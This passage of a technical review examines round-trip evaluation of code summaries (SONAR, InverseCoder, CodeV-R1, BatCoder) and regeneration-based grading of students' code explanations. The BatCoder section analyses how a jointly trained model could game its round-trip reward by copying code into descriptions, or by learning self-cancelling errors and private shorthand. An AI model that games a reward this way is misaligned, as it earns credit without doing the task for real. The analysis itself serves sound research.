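|---|---|---|---|
| Translation is correct | 0.41 | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Translations are varied | −0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Optimised program is correct | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Optimised program is faster | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Written tests are correct | 0.41 | −0.21 | 0.20 |
| Retrieval finds the right program | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Conciseness and Fluency had almost no relation to any of these results. The headline claim is that SONAR's correlations are up to 14 times those of the best older metric, but large ratios are easy to get when the older metric's correlation is close to zero.

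The highest correlation, 0.59, is the least surprising because Correctness and the optimisation task are measured in similar ways. In both, a model writes a program from the description, which is then run against the original program for Correctness and against tests for optimisation. Translation is much the same task in Java. Gemini, Qwen and OLMo performed these tasks, and SONAR uses the same three models as generators. The correlations therefore mainly show that a description that leads to working code once is likely to do so again.

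Test writing is better evidence, because the model has to predict the function's outputs instead of rebuilding it. Success at this task still has a correlation of 0.41 with Correctness, and 0.33 after the researchers adjust for the other three scores. Retrieval differs even more from regeneration, because the search model writes no code. Correctness has no significant relation to success at retrieval, and Abstraction has a weak one.

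The correlation between abstraction and the variety of translations is only 0.28, although abstraction should also predict variety almost by definition, since both measure how much programs from the same description differ. SONAR compares the structure and wording of Python programs from three models, while the translation task compares the text of five Java programs from one model. Even with these differences, we would expect a stronger correlation if both measurements mainly reflected a stable property of the description.

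Differences in difficulty between the functions may account for part of the correlations. Each of the 100 functions has many descriptions, and the analysis pools them all. An easy function tends to get high Correctness scores and good translations however its descriptions are worded, and a hard one tends to do badly on both. The pooled data would then show a correlation even if differences between descriptions of the same function had no effect. The researchers adjusted for their other scores but not for the function, so it is too strong to call the correlations "genuine signals that the summary itself drives downstream performance".

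The negative correlation between Abstraction and test writing is plausible. A test needs an exact output, and an abstract description is more likely to leave out details such as a return value of −1 when a search fails.

### Accurate descriptions that follow the code

When the prompt asked only for a summary, most modern models in the study averaged between 0.75 and 1.00 on Correctness but between 0.25 and 0.50 on Abstraction. Phi-3.5 Mini, with only 3.8 billion parameters, reached 0.82 on Correctness, not far behind Gemini and Kimi. CodeT5, a much smaller model trained specifically to summarise code, wrote more abstract but less accurate descriptions.

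Gemini's descriptions often listed the steps of the implementation in order and reused words from the code. This helps the next model reproduce the behaviour but leaves it few choices in how to implement it. In one of the paper's examples, the description names the original program's data structures and variables, which reappear in every regenerated program. Gemini's descriptions were also the least concise, with a Conciseness score of 0.42, compared with 0.90 for CodeT5.

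Word-for-word recitation may be as unlikely as Allamanis and colleagues assumed, but SONAR's results suggest that milder copying is common. Their test limited such copying with a 128-character cap but did not measure it. Students' line-by-line explanations can pass a round trip through the same kind of copying.

A high Correctness score with a low Abstraction score is weak evidence that a model knows what a function is for, because a model can write or follow a list of steps without knowing their purpose.

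A low Abstraction score doesn't show that the model can't state a function's purpose. A list of steps is a reasonable response to "Summarize the following Python function", which doesn't mention purpose. With an instruction to avoid low-level details, or with two example summaries, Abstraction rose by up to about 10 percentage points and Correctness stayed about the same. So at least part of the low score reflects a style that a different prompt can change.

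Some functions also have few natural implementations. Nearly every programmer will write `a + b` to add two numbers, so even a perfectly abstract description of that function will score close to 0.

The regenerating models limit the variety further, because they tend to choose the same solutions. In *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026), 24 models each wrote 50 programs for each of 1,000 contest problems. The problem statements specify what a program must do but not how, so they are about as abstract as a complete description can be. The best model scored 4.84 on an estimate of the number of distinct algorithms, while human-written solutions scored 14.27. Pooling the programs of all 24 models increased variety less than giving one model a well-chosen prompt.

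Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same model are more alike than programs from different models. In C++, the average similarity was 0.76 within a model and 0.55 between models, on a scale that combines text, structure and data flow. In a quarter of SONAR's 36 pairs, both programs come from the same model.

For many functions, the highest Abstraction score that a description can realistically get is therefore well below 1, but nobody knows how far below, so it's hard to say whether 0.4 is low. HumanEval and MBPP include problem descriptions written by people, and scoring those would give a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't report their Abstraction scores. It also leaves Abstraction out of the test with different generators, on the grounds that the score already combines three models. A different set of three could still give higher or lower scores throughout.

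A high Abstraction score can also be misleading. "Returns a value from the list" is so vague that nine programs might return different things, such as the first item, the largest or the average. SONAR would count that variety as abstraction because it doesn't check whether the programs work. Discarding programs that fail the fuzzing test before measuring variety would fix much of this. Half of the similarity score also depends on the words in the code, so two programs that use the same algorithm with different variable names seem more different than they are.

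The renaming experiments in *When Names Disappear* suggest that even an accurate, abstract description may depend more on the function's name than on its code. Shen and colleagues found that changing the prompt and adding training didn't remove this kind of dependence. SONAR leaves names in place for both steps, so a model could read only the name `is_palindrome`, write "checks whether the text is a palindrome", and score well on Correctness and Abstraction.

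## Training models on their own round trips: CodeV-R1, BatCoder and InverseCoder

SONAR only scores descriptions, but round trips can also produce training data. Public code is plentiful, but good descriptions of it are scarce, so researchers have a model describe existing programs and then train a model on the pairs of code and description. Some of the descriptions will be wrong, and regenerating the code from them is a way to find the bad ones without a human reader.

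This check can work as a filter or as a reward. A filter runs before training and discards pairs that fail the check. A reward is used in reinforcement learning, where the model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A filter may miss a bad description, but it doesn't affect how the model writes the next one. A reward for descriptions does, because it trains the model to write whatever raises the score.

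### Training on self-written descriptions

An earlier method, *InverseCoder* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), did without the check. The team began with open models they had trained on about 110,000 instructions and answers from GPT-4. They extracted the code from the answers and had the trained model write ten new instructions for each program. They then asked the same model whether the program correctly answered each instruction, and kept the instruction with the highest probability of a "yes". They trained a fresh copy of the base model first on about 90,000 of these new pairs, then on GPT-4's original pairs.

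The team worked from code to description because they had found that models describe code better than they write it. On MBPP problems with extra tests, two models wrote correct programs 62.4% and 70.2% of the time. When the same models described correct solutions, GPT-4 rebuilt working programs from 74.3% and 79.0% of the descriptions. GPT-4 is a much stronger programmer than either model, so it could have filled in details that the descriptions left out. People who tried to rebuild programs from 30 of each model's descriptions succeeded with 26 and 24, which supports the finding, though the sample is small.

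The extra training raised a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model's score from 72.6% to 76.2% on HumanEval and from 69.3% to 70.6% on MBPP. A DeepSeek model of similar size improved from 77.4% to 79.9% on HumanEval and from 77.8% to 78.6% on MBPP. A second round, in which the improved model wrote the instructions, did not improve the scores significantly.

Wu and colleagues also measured self-consistency on MBPP, using a test much like a one-step IdentityChain. After training, the CodeLlama model's score rose from 69.0% to 76.0% and the DeepSeek model's from 76.1% to 80.4%. They suggest the models may write better code because training narrowed the gap between their ability to describe code and their ability to write it.

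Self-consistency rose by 7.0 and 4.3 points, while accuracy on the same benchmark rose by only 1.3 and 0.8. The new models were trained on 90,000 instructions that a closely related model had written, so they may have become better at generating code from descriptions in that style. This would raise self-consistency even if their own descriptions were no more accurate than before.

In another experiment, the team completed the round trip by having the model regenerate code from its new instructions, then trained on the regenerated code. The CodeLlama model then scored 73.2% on HumanEval instead of 76.2%, and 67.7% on MBPP instead of 70.6%. The team hadn't run the regenerated code to see whether it did the same thing as the original.

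### A filter for chip-design code

Zhu and colleagues added this check when they built CodeV-R1, a model that writes Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Companies keep most of their chip designs secret, so public pairs of Verilog code and descriptions are scarce. The team collected Verilog from GitHub and used it as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3 read about 150,000 pieces of code and wrote a problem for each, to which the code should be the exact answer. The problem included a list of the circuit's inputs and outputs.
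2. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, wrote new code from each problem.
3. The team dropped problems that either of two Qwen models could solve in five attempts. They also dropped originals that a standard tool couldn't turn into a circuit, and regenerated code that resembled the test benchmarks. About 87,000 examples remained.
4. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and code on these examples.
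5. They kept the problems for which DeepSeek-R1's code behaved like the original, then dropped those that the newly trained model solved in all five attempts. About 3,100 remained.
6. They continued with reinforcement learning on the 3,100. An answer earned 1 if it had the right format and behaved like the original code, and 0 otherwise.

So only the last 3,100 examples had passed a complete round trip. That is about 2% of the starting number, but the success rate was higher, because the team also removed many successful round trips for being too easy. Without the filter based on the Qwen models, they had 16,000 problems.

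The difficulty filters probably also remove descriptions that restate the code line by line, because they drop examples that a small model can turn back into code in one of five attempts. The team didn't include the filters for this purpose, and line-by-line descriptions of long circuits could still get through, but most round trips in earlier sections had no such protection against copying.

The 87,000 examples could be useful without the check because the model in that stage learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers rather than the original code. If DeepSeek-V3 misdescribed a circuit and DeepSeek-R1 then correctly built the circuit described, the description and answer were still a good training example. In the reinforcement learning stage, however, the model's answers were checked against the original code, so a wrong description would have made the task impossible or rewarded the wrong answer.

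In one of the team's examples of bad data, a file declares a module named `div_unsigned` with inputs and outputs but no logic, followed by comments in which a design tool recorded its settings. DeepSeek-V3 described it as a working circuit that divides 32-bit numbers in 11 stages. Like GPT-4 with the altered `get_min`, it described what the code seemed to be for. The round trip should reject this pair, because a working divider and an empty module behave differently.

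### How reliable the test bench is

The team compares two circuits by simulating both on the same random inputs. Many circuits have memory, which changes at each tick of a clock and returns to its starting state on a reset signal, so a program first identifies the clock and reset inputs from the original code. A circuit without memory gets 100 runs of 1,000 inputs each. Most circuits with memory get two such sets of runs, one with a normal reset at the start and one with resets at random times. Any difference in output counts as a failure.

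Zhu and colleagues first used this test bench to compare pieces of code with themselves. It wrongly reported a difference in 0.3% of cases, compared with 7.6% for test benches that DeepSeek-V3 wrote. They then had DeepSeek-V3 plant subtle errors in circuits with memory. Their test bench detected 65% of the errors, compared with 40% for DeepSeek-V3's.

Missing about a third of subtle errors is a serious weakness. Random inputs rarely trigger rare behaviour. If a circuit should respond to one particular 32-bit value, a test with 100,000 random inputs has only about a 1 in 43,000 chance of including it.

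The weakness matters more for hard problems, because a larger share of the answers that pass will be wrong. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 answers 300 of 1,000 problems correctly and all 300 pass. If the test bench also passed 35% of the 700 wrong answers, 245 of the 545 examples that passed would be wrong. The real share is probably much lower, because most wrong answers to a hard problem are more obviously wrong than code with a planted error. The team acknowledges that some low-quality data may remain.

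### What the checked data contributed

The table gives pass@1, in percent, on three collections of circuit-design problems. RTLLM's circuits average about 50 lines, compared with 16 for VerilogEval.

| Model | VerilogEval v2 | RTLLM v1.1 | RTLLM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 31.3 | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 65.2 | 57.4 | 57.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.8 | 72.9 | 68.0 |
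| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 64.7 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, which used data that had not passed the round trip. But after imitation alone, the small model still trailed DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on every benchmark. Reinforcement learning on the 3,100 checked examples then took it past DeepSeek-R1 on both versions of RTLLM. The gain on VerilogEval was much smaller. The small model did badly on problems with tables or diagrams, which make up nearly 30% of VerilogEval and none of RTLLM.

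These results combine the effects of checking the data and of reinforcement learning. To separate them, Zhu and colleagues made another set of 14,000 problems and used DeepSeek-R1's code as the answer key without comparing it with the original. The model earned lower rewards throughout training on this set. They conclude that correct answer keys are critical.

They report only the rewards from this experiment, not benchmark scores for the resulting model. Lower rewards are expected when some answer keys are wrong, because the model can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake. The size of the sets also affects rewards. At 128 problems per step, a run of 300 steps would go through the 3,100 problems about 12 times but the 14,000 fewer than three times, and a model should earn higher rewards on problems it has practised more often. The claim is plausible, but the experiment doesn't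 show how much the round trip improved the finished model.

### When a perfect round trip implies a correct description

Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for their filter. Let Y be a program, X the description that a model writes of it, and Y′ the program that a model regenerates from X. Their theorem states that if the round trip is certain to preserve the program's behaviour, then both steps are certain to be correct:

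$$\Pr[Y' \equiv Y] = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[X \text{ describes } Y \text{ and } Y' \text{ implements } X] = 1$$

The theorem assumes that if either model is certain to give a particular output for some input, that output is equivalent to the input. This means that any description the first model is certain to write is correct, as is any program the second model is certain to write.

The proof uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain someone is about which program they have. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once they see X. The proof treats programs that behave identically as the same program. Since Y′ comes from X alone, it can't contain more information about Y than X does. If the round trip is perfect, Y′ removes all uncertainty about Y. Together, these facts give:

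$$H(Y) = I(Y;Y') \le I(Y;X) \le H(Y)$$

So all the terms must be equal, and X also removes all uncertainty about Y. Someone who knew the describing model's habits could therefore tell from the description exactly which program it came from.

Identifying the program isn't enough to make the description correct. If every program had a serial number and the first model wrote only that number, it would identify the program without describing it. The proof needs the assumption to get from identifying the program to describing it.

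Sorting gives an example of what would go wrong without it. Suppose the first model always calls ascending order "descending" and descending order "ascending", and the second model always reads the two words the wrong way round:

| Original code | Description | Regenerated code |
|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)` | "Sort the list in descending order" | `sorted(xs)` |
| `sorted(xs, reverse=True)` | "Sort the list in ascending order" | `sorted(xs, reverse=True)` |

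If a model always describes an ascending sort as "sort in descending order" and always answers that description with an ascending sort, every round trip succeeds even though every description is wrong. The paper's own example, in which the models confuse adders and multipliers, works the same way. The assumption excludes both cases because the models in them are certain of a wrong output.

Compensating errors can be more complicated than a swap. Let π be any one-to-one rearrangement of a set of programs. Suppose the first model describes program f by correctly describing π(f) instead, and the second model correctly reads the description but then applies π in reverse. The result is always the original program:

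$$\pi^{-1}(\pi(f)) = f$$

With n different programs, there are n! such rearrangements, and only the one that leaves every program in place describes every program correctly. For ten programs, that is one out of 3,628,800, but all of them get a perfect round-trip score. A rearrangement can swap two programs and leave the rest in place, so correct descriptions of eight programs don't guarantee correct descriptions of the other two.

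The theorem also has a shorter proof, which shows more clearly how much the assumption contributes. If the round trip never fails, the second model must always turn the first model's description of f into a program equivalent to f. By the assumption, an output that certain is correct for the description it came from, so the description correctly describes f. This proof needs only the half of the assumption about the second model and avoids a step in the paper's proof, H(X) = H(Y), which is true only if the first model always describes a given program the same way.

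A perfect round trip shows that the descriptions are correct if we can trust the regenerating model to read them correctly. Researchers can test this ability separately by giving the model descriptions written by people, as HumanEval does. A model that reads "descending" as "ascending" would fail that test.

The assumption is very strong, though. At temperature 0, nearly every output is certain, so taken literally it would make almost everything a model wrote correct. Zhu and colleagues say they mean only that the behaviour a capable model produces from a precise description becomes more and more stable. But stable behaviour can still be wrong. GPT-4 wrote "the smallest element" for both versions of `get_min`, and there is no reason to think asking again would have fixed the error.

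The assumption also rules out confident guessing. If a function's name alone leads the second model to write the same program every time, even a useless description would have to count as precise. Such guesses are probably much more common than swapped meanings, and module names such as `div_unsigned` can prompt them in Verilog too.

The theorem also applies only when success is certain. The team ran one round trip per piece of code and checked it with a test bench that misses some errors. They describe their data as good "with a high probability", but the theorem doesn't give a probability for a round trip that succeeded once. Using separate models for the two steps makes matching errors less likely, though DeepSeek developed both models from the same base.

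### Using the round trip as the reward

In CodeV-R1, DeepSeek-V3 writes all the descriptions before training begins, so the model being trained can't influence them. In *BatCoder*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model both to describe code and to regenerate it from the description. Their method needs no human-written descriptions, tests or stronger model. They started from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. For training data, they took functions in languages including Python, Ruby and Go from a public collection and discarded the accompanying text.

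For each function c, the model writes eight descriptions. A filter checks their format, and the model regenerates the code once from each description that passes. If d is a description and c′ the code that comes back from it, the rewards are:

$$R_{\text{code}} = S(c, c') \qquad\qquad R_{\text{description}} = S(c, c') \times F(d)$$

S measures how similar the regenerated code is to the original, from 0 to 1. F is 1 if the description fits the required format exactly, 0.5 if it contains extra text, and 0 if it is unusable. An unusable description gets no reward, and the model doesn't try to regenerate code from it. If S is 0.8, the regeneration step gets a reward of 0.8. The description step also gets 0.8 if its format was perfect, but only 0.4 if the model added a remark at the end.

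Training subtracts the average reward for the step from each output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. It then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The usual form of this algorithm also penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point, but Xu and colleagues removed the penalty because they found that it restricted learning too much.

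A "description" in BatCoder must include a line of code, the function's definition line, which gives its name and inputs. It must also have at least one line about what the function does and at least one example of an input and output. In a step BatCoder calls "rewriting", the filter takes the text between two tags, looks for these parts, and only deletes whatever comes after them.

The filter blocks the simplest form of recitation by removing the function's body if the model pastes it after the required parts. But it doesn't compare the description with the original code, so the model can still restate each line in the comment. The only limit on length is 1,500 tokens, far more than the 128 characters that Allamanis and colleagues allowed. The definition line also reveals the function's name, and the team didn't measure how well the model could regenerate the code from that line alone.

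### A reward that doesn't run the code

The similarity measure comes from the same research group. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CSSG*, turn each program into a graph with a node for each operation. The links, or edges, show which operations use another's result and which run only under a certain condition. The graph edit distance (GED) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one graph into the other. The score is:

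$$\mathrm{CSSG} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{GED}}{\text{total number of nodes and edges in both graphs}}$$

Because this measure doesn't run the programs, BatCoder can learn from functions that have no tests or that work only inside a larger application. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the main reward for translation between programming languages on running the code, when its behaviour can be tested. It reports that rewards for descriptions usually measure similarity to a reference text. BatCoder needs neither tests nor reference texts, but the quality of its reward depends on how well structural similarity reflects behaviour.

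The evidence on that is weak. Lu and colleagues took solutions to programming contests and compared the scores of pairs of correct solutions with those of pairs containing one correct and one incorrect solution. In C++, Python and Java, the pairs of correct solutions scored higher by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. With BLEU, the gap was only 0.04. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.16 means that a pair of correct solutions outscores a mixed pair about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team didn't test Ruby or Go.

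This was a hard test because two correct solutions may use different algorithms, while an incorrect one may contain only a small mistake. But regenerated code presents the same difficulty, so the faulty `sorted(xs)[-2]` would probably score higher than the correct version with `max`.

The reward therefore favours descriptions that specify the method, because code regenerated with a different method is less similar to the original. Li and colleagues' 2024 loop had the same problem, but it used the scores only to select among descriptions, whereas here they are used to train the model that writes them.

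### Small gains in Python and Go

The table gives pass@1, in percent, before and after BatCoder training.

| Benchmark | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| HumanEval with more tests | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| MBPP | 73.0 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| MBPP with more tests | 62.2 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| Go | 33.8 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 39.0 |
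| Ruby | 0.0 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 13.0 |

Every score rose, but most of the gains were small. The larger model solved three more of HumanEval's 164 problems. The paper also doesn't compare its Python results with those of a model that received ordinary training on the same functions, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the round trip.

The Python results are some evidence against compensating errors. People wrote the problems in HumanEval and MBPP, so a model that had started giving ordinary words private meanings should have done worse on them. However, these results test only the regeneration step. No benchmark in the table scores the model's descriptions, although Xu and colleagues conclude that training also improved documentation.

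### Ruby from zero

The most striking result is in Ruby, where the smaller model went from solving none of the problems to solving 10.6%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the base models may have seen little Ruby in training, but that seems unlikely to explain a score of exactly zero. The problems come from MultiPL-E, which translates Python benchmarks into other languages, and the same model solved 73.8% of HumanEval in Python and a third of the problems in Go. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, an older CodeLlama model that specialises in Python scored between 27% and 36% in six other languages.

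A mismatch in output format is a more likely explanation for at least part of the failure. MultiPL-E gives a model the beginning of a function to continue. A model trained to chat may instead start with an explanation or repeat the definition line. The combined text then may not run, even if the Ruby code inside it is correct.

BatCoder gives the model practice in this format. The Ruby instructions require each description to end with the definition line and the spaces that begin the next line. The model then regenerates the code by continuing from that point, as it must on the benchmark. It may therefore have learned more about how to continue a Ruby function than about Ruby.

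The team compared different kinds of training for the smaller model on Ruby:

| Training | Ruby pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Rewards for the regeneration step only | 1.9 |
| Ordinary training on the base model's descriptions and the original code | 6.2 |
| Rewards for both steps | 10.6 |

These percentages correspond to 0, 3, 10 and 17 of 161 problems. Xu and colleagues conclude from the 1.9% that training the description step is important, because vague descriptions give the regeneration step little to learn from.

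The format could also account for much of this pattern. Ordinary training got 10 of the 17 problems without any reward for good descriptions. The required descriptions contain much Ruby formatting, including the definition line, and the same parameters handle both steps, so training the description step also gives the model practice writing Ruby in the benchmark's layout. Removing that training takes away this practice as well as the better descriptions.

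Rewarding only the regeneration step barely helped, even though it also gives practice in continuing from a definition line, and this counts against the format explanation. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that a model already produces occasionally, so it may be slow to fix a format that the model almost never gets right.

The paper doesn't report how many of the base model's answers ran at all, which would largely settle the matter. Until someone counts them, the gains of about one to five points in Python and Go are a better guide to what BatCoder adds.

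### What the reward does to descriptions

The paper compares descriptions of one function before and after training. The function, `sign_in`, is a helper for testing a website written in Ruby. According to Xu and colleagues, the base model's description was generic and mostly restated that the function performs a login. The trained model's description begins with the purpose, which is to simulate a user signing in, and then goes through the code:

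| Code | Trained model's description |
|---|---|
| `visit new_user_session_path` | "visits the login path" |
| `within('#new_user')` | Not mentioned |
| Two `fill_in` lines | "fills in the email and password" |
| `click_button 'Log in'` | "clicking the log in button" |

The required example of an input and output then repeats the same steps instead of giving an output, this time with the exact name `new_user_session_path` and the button's label. The format may be part of the reason, since the function has no useful output to show.

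The team regards the trained model's description as better because it is more detailed and follows the code's flow. It is certainly more useful for regenerating the code, but it also shows signs of copying, since it follows the order of the statements and repeats names from the code. It would probably score higher on SONAR's Correctness measure and lower on its Abstraction measure. For a programmer who wants to know what `sign_in` is for, it adds little to "logs a user in".

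One example that the team chose can't show how common this copying is. But the reward encourages it, and it is a milder form of the recitation that Allamanis and colleagues warned about. Xu and colleagues report that the rewards for both steps rose steadily along with the Ruby score, and take this as a sign that the reward serves its purpose, but more copying would also raise the rewards.

Training both steps together could in principle also teach a model to make errors that cancel out. If it wrote "descending" for ascending order and read the word the same way, it would still earn the full reward, and the team had switched off the penalty that would have kept the model close to its original use of words. The model's existing knowledge of English makes such a swap unlikely, and the benchmark results show no sign of one. It is more plausible that the model would learn a shorthand, leaving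 out details that it will fill in correctly but another reader might not.

CodeV-R1 avoids both problems in its reinforcement learning stage because it never rewards the model for writing a description, but this also means the model doesn't learn to write better ones. To train descriptions more safely, a researcher could have an independent model regenerate the code, as SONAR does. A private shorthand would then get no reward, but copying the code would still be rewarded, so the reward would also need a term for abstraction. A researcher could also keep the training as it is and take the same two measurements on BatCoder's descriptions from before and after training, to see whether they had become more useful to other models or just closer to the code.

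## Students' explanations graded by regenerating the code

Programming teachers use the same round trip to test students. A student reads a function and explains it in plain English, a model writes a new function from the explanation, and the student passes if the new function passes the tests. *Integrating Natural Language Prompting Tasks in Introductory Programming Courses* (2024) describes the student's job as, in effect, reverse-engineering a prompt that could have produced the code. Teachers graded such explanations by hand long before they had models to do it, so the automatic grades can be compared with human ones.

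### Line-by-line accounts and statements of purpose

*Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) traces "Explain in Plain English" questions to a 2006 study of beginners. Each question shows students a short piece of code and asks for a high-level description, often warning them not to describe it line by line. Students who do well on these questions also tend to be better at writing code.

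Researchers often sort students' answers with the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), an education research scale for how well an answer connects the parts of a topic. The table uses the four levels as defined in *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (Denny, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The example answers, which describe `second_largest`, are invented.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Would the regenerated code pass? |
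|---|---|---|---|
| Prestructural | Serious misconception | "Removes the last two items from the list" | No |
| Unistructural | Partly right or incomplete | "Returns the second largest value" | Only if no test repeats the largest value |
| Multistructural | Complete, but part by part | "Makes a set, sorts it, returns the item at index −2" | Yes |
| Relational | States the overall purpose | "Returns the second-largest distinct value" | Yes |

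Teachers want the relational answer, but the multistructural one also passes the tests. SONAR's abstraction score is meant to measure much the same difference automatically.

Hand grading is slow, and graders have to agree on what counts as a high-level explanation. An earlier automatic grader matched trained teaching assistants, but it needed many human-graded answers for every new question. With regeneration, a teacher needs only the function and some tests, and students can see the code their explanations produced.

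### Agreement with human graders

Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, tried this method on 6,380 answers to 42 questions from past exams in an introductory Python course for non-technical majors at a large US university. Teaching assistants had already marked each answer right or wrong, counting it right only if it was correct, unambiguous and high-level. GPT-4 then wrote a function from each answer.

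The automatic and human grades had a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, which researchers usually call moderate agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). In most of the disagreements, the human graders failed an answer whose regenerated code passed the tests.

Smith and Zilles also generated five functions from each answer and tried two grading rules, one that passed the answer if most of the functions worked and one that passed it if any did. Kappa barely changed, so chance in the regeneration step explains little of the disagreement. The main cause is that tests can't check whether an answer is high-level.

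Grading by regeneration agreed least with the human graders on very short functions. For `sum(lst)/len(lst)`, an answer that describes dividing the sum of the list by its length produces working code, but the graders wanted "average" or a similar word. Agreement was much better on some longer functions with a familiar pattern, such as adding up the positive numbers in a list, where kappa exceeded 0.8. Students had reason to name what these functions compute, since narrating the loop takes more words and the course had taught them to recognise the patterns.

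Some good answers failed. This function returns the part of a text between two markers:

```python
def foo(x, y, z):
    return x[x.index(y)+1 : x.index(z)]
```

Human graders would accept the student explanation "return the substring that is in between y and z". GPT-4 was given only the explanation, not the function's inputs, and wrote code that searches for the letters "y" and "z".

In one example of leniency, the paper gives two answers for a function that tests whether a number is even, and describes them as correct but too low-level. But both answers check for a remainder of 1, which is the test for an odd number. Either the answers belong to a different question, or GPT-4 generated the right code from a wrong description.

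These students had practised with the graders' rubric all term. In a course without that training, line-by-line answers would probably be more common and agreement would be lower.

Denny and colleagues used the method in a compulsory programming course for engineering students at the University of Auckland, with 889 enrolled. The students explained eight short C functions, each named `foo`, with up to 20 attempts per function. Between 96.3% and 99.8% of students eventually solved each exercise, so solving one was little evidence of whether a student was strong or weak.

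The team didn't compare the automatic grades with a teacher's, but two researchers sorted 1,600 answers by SOLO level, with a kappa of 0.79 on the answers they both sorted. Nearly all answers with a misconception failed, and the great majority of relational answers passed. Line-by-line answers passed only somewhat more often than they failed, perhaps because they can contain small ambiguities that a human would overlook. For one exercise, the passing answers ranged from "find how many numbers divisible by 2" to a long paragraph on how the loop counter starts at zero and goes up by one.

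### Attempts to reject line-by-line answers

For the last four functions, Denny and colleagues limited answers to about 250 characters, roughly twice the limit in the 2024 round-trip test. The very long answers disappeared, and the share of relational answers rose. But the median length hardly changed, and by then the students had more practice and different functions to explain, so the limit may not have caused the rise.

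*Counting the Trees in the Forest* describes a more direct check. GPT-4o splits an answer into parts and matches each part to the lines of code it describes. An answer that states the function's purpose should match the function as a whole, while one that narrates the code breaks into many parts. The check was tested on answers to the same eight Auckland exercises, in which 841 students took part, and agreed with human labels 81% of the time (kappa 0.61). That figure may be a little high, because the researchers tried several cut-offs on the same answers they used to measure agreement.

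Counting parts can also penalise a complete answer. If a student writes that a function returns the position of the first zero, or −1 if there is none, the −1 is likely to count as a separate part, even though the unit tests require that detail. Smith and colleagues suggest filtering out such parts, but someone would have to choose them for each question.

A teacher can also skip regeneration and have a model judge the answer directly. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 reached 86% accuracy this way in an earlier comparison. The best graders in that comparison, including the older one trained on human-graded answers, all scored between 86% and 88%.

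Orgill and colleagues also cite an experiment on how wrong grades affect students. Wrongly passing an answer harmed learning, because students seldom suspect a mistake in their favour, while wrongly failing one harmed only some students. This makes leniency the more worrying error in homework. In their own trial, with 155 students in an introductory course, students who saw a grader's past accuracy rated it as more accurate but were no more willing to let it grade a test.

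### Vague answers that the model completes

Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *ReDefining Code Comprehension*, removed the room for narration by asking for a function name of at most ten words. On the final exam of a large introductory course in the US, 366 students each named one of four functions, with three attempts. Line-by-line answers almost vanished, and nearly all the names that stated the purpose properly passed. One of the functions was this:

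```python
def foo(x: List[str], n: int):
    k = 0
    for s in x:
        if len(s) == n:
            k += 1
    return k
```

The name `count_strings` passed, although it omits the detail that the function counts only strings of length n. GPT-4o also received the input types, and there are few sensible things to do with a list of strings and a whole number. The name `find_distance_to_zero` passed for a function that makes every number in a list positive.

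The researchers graded the answers again, this time generating five functions from each name and requiring all five to pass. This rejected `count_strings` but not `count_same_length`, and it rejected very few good names. The paper gives the temperature as 0, which should make the five functions nearly identical, so a higher temperature might have rejected more of the bad names. The researchers also concede that they judged the names harshly, since a person who could see the inputs might find `count_strings` clear enough.

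It would help to know how often GPT-4o writes the right function from the inputs alone. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that check for Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on 48 beginners' exercises. Given only the first line of each function, Codex succeeded 5.2% of the time on average, but it succeeded 92.5% of the time on `exp(lst, val)`, which raises each number in a list to a power. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) reports that 85% of the students who attempted `exp` wrote a successful description. Most of them could probably have passed with a description that contained almost no information.

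Easy passes are still common in newer data. *Commenting with Copilot* (Giacaman, Terragni and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,161 students in a second-year Java course at Auckland from 2023 to 2026. The students saw screenshots of three short Java classes and rebuilt them by writing comments for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. By the end, 99.3% of the rebuilt classes passed the tests. However, the starter files already contained outlines of the methods, and the tests missed 16% to 27% of the mutations the researchers planted.

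Giacaman and colleagues classify 77% of the comments as stating what the code should do and 21% as stating how. This differs from the SOLO distinction, because "Return false if the amount is less than 0" counts as a "what" comment even though it can restate a single line. Comments that covered several steps at once were the most likely to explain how (94.3%), although a statement of purpose would have been most useful there.

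*Explain Your Code* (2026) reports on a course that dropped regeneration and instead had an AI examiner question students about code they had submitted. Scores from the 16-minute conversation differed among students whom the course's tests did not distinguish. The scores were unrelated to the quality of the submitted code but correlated with students' standing across their degree. The AI examiner has not yet been compared with human examiners.

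### When the reader is at fault

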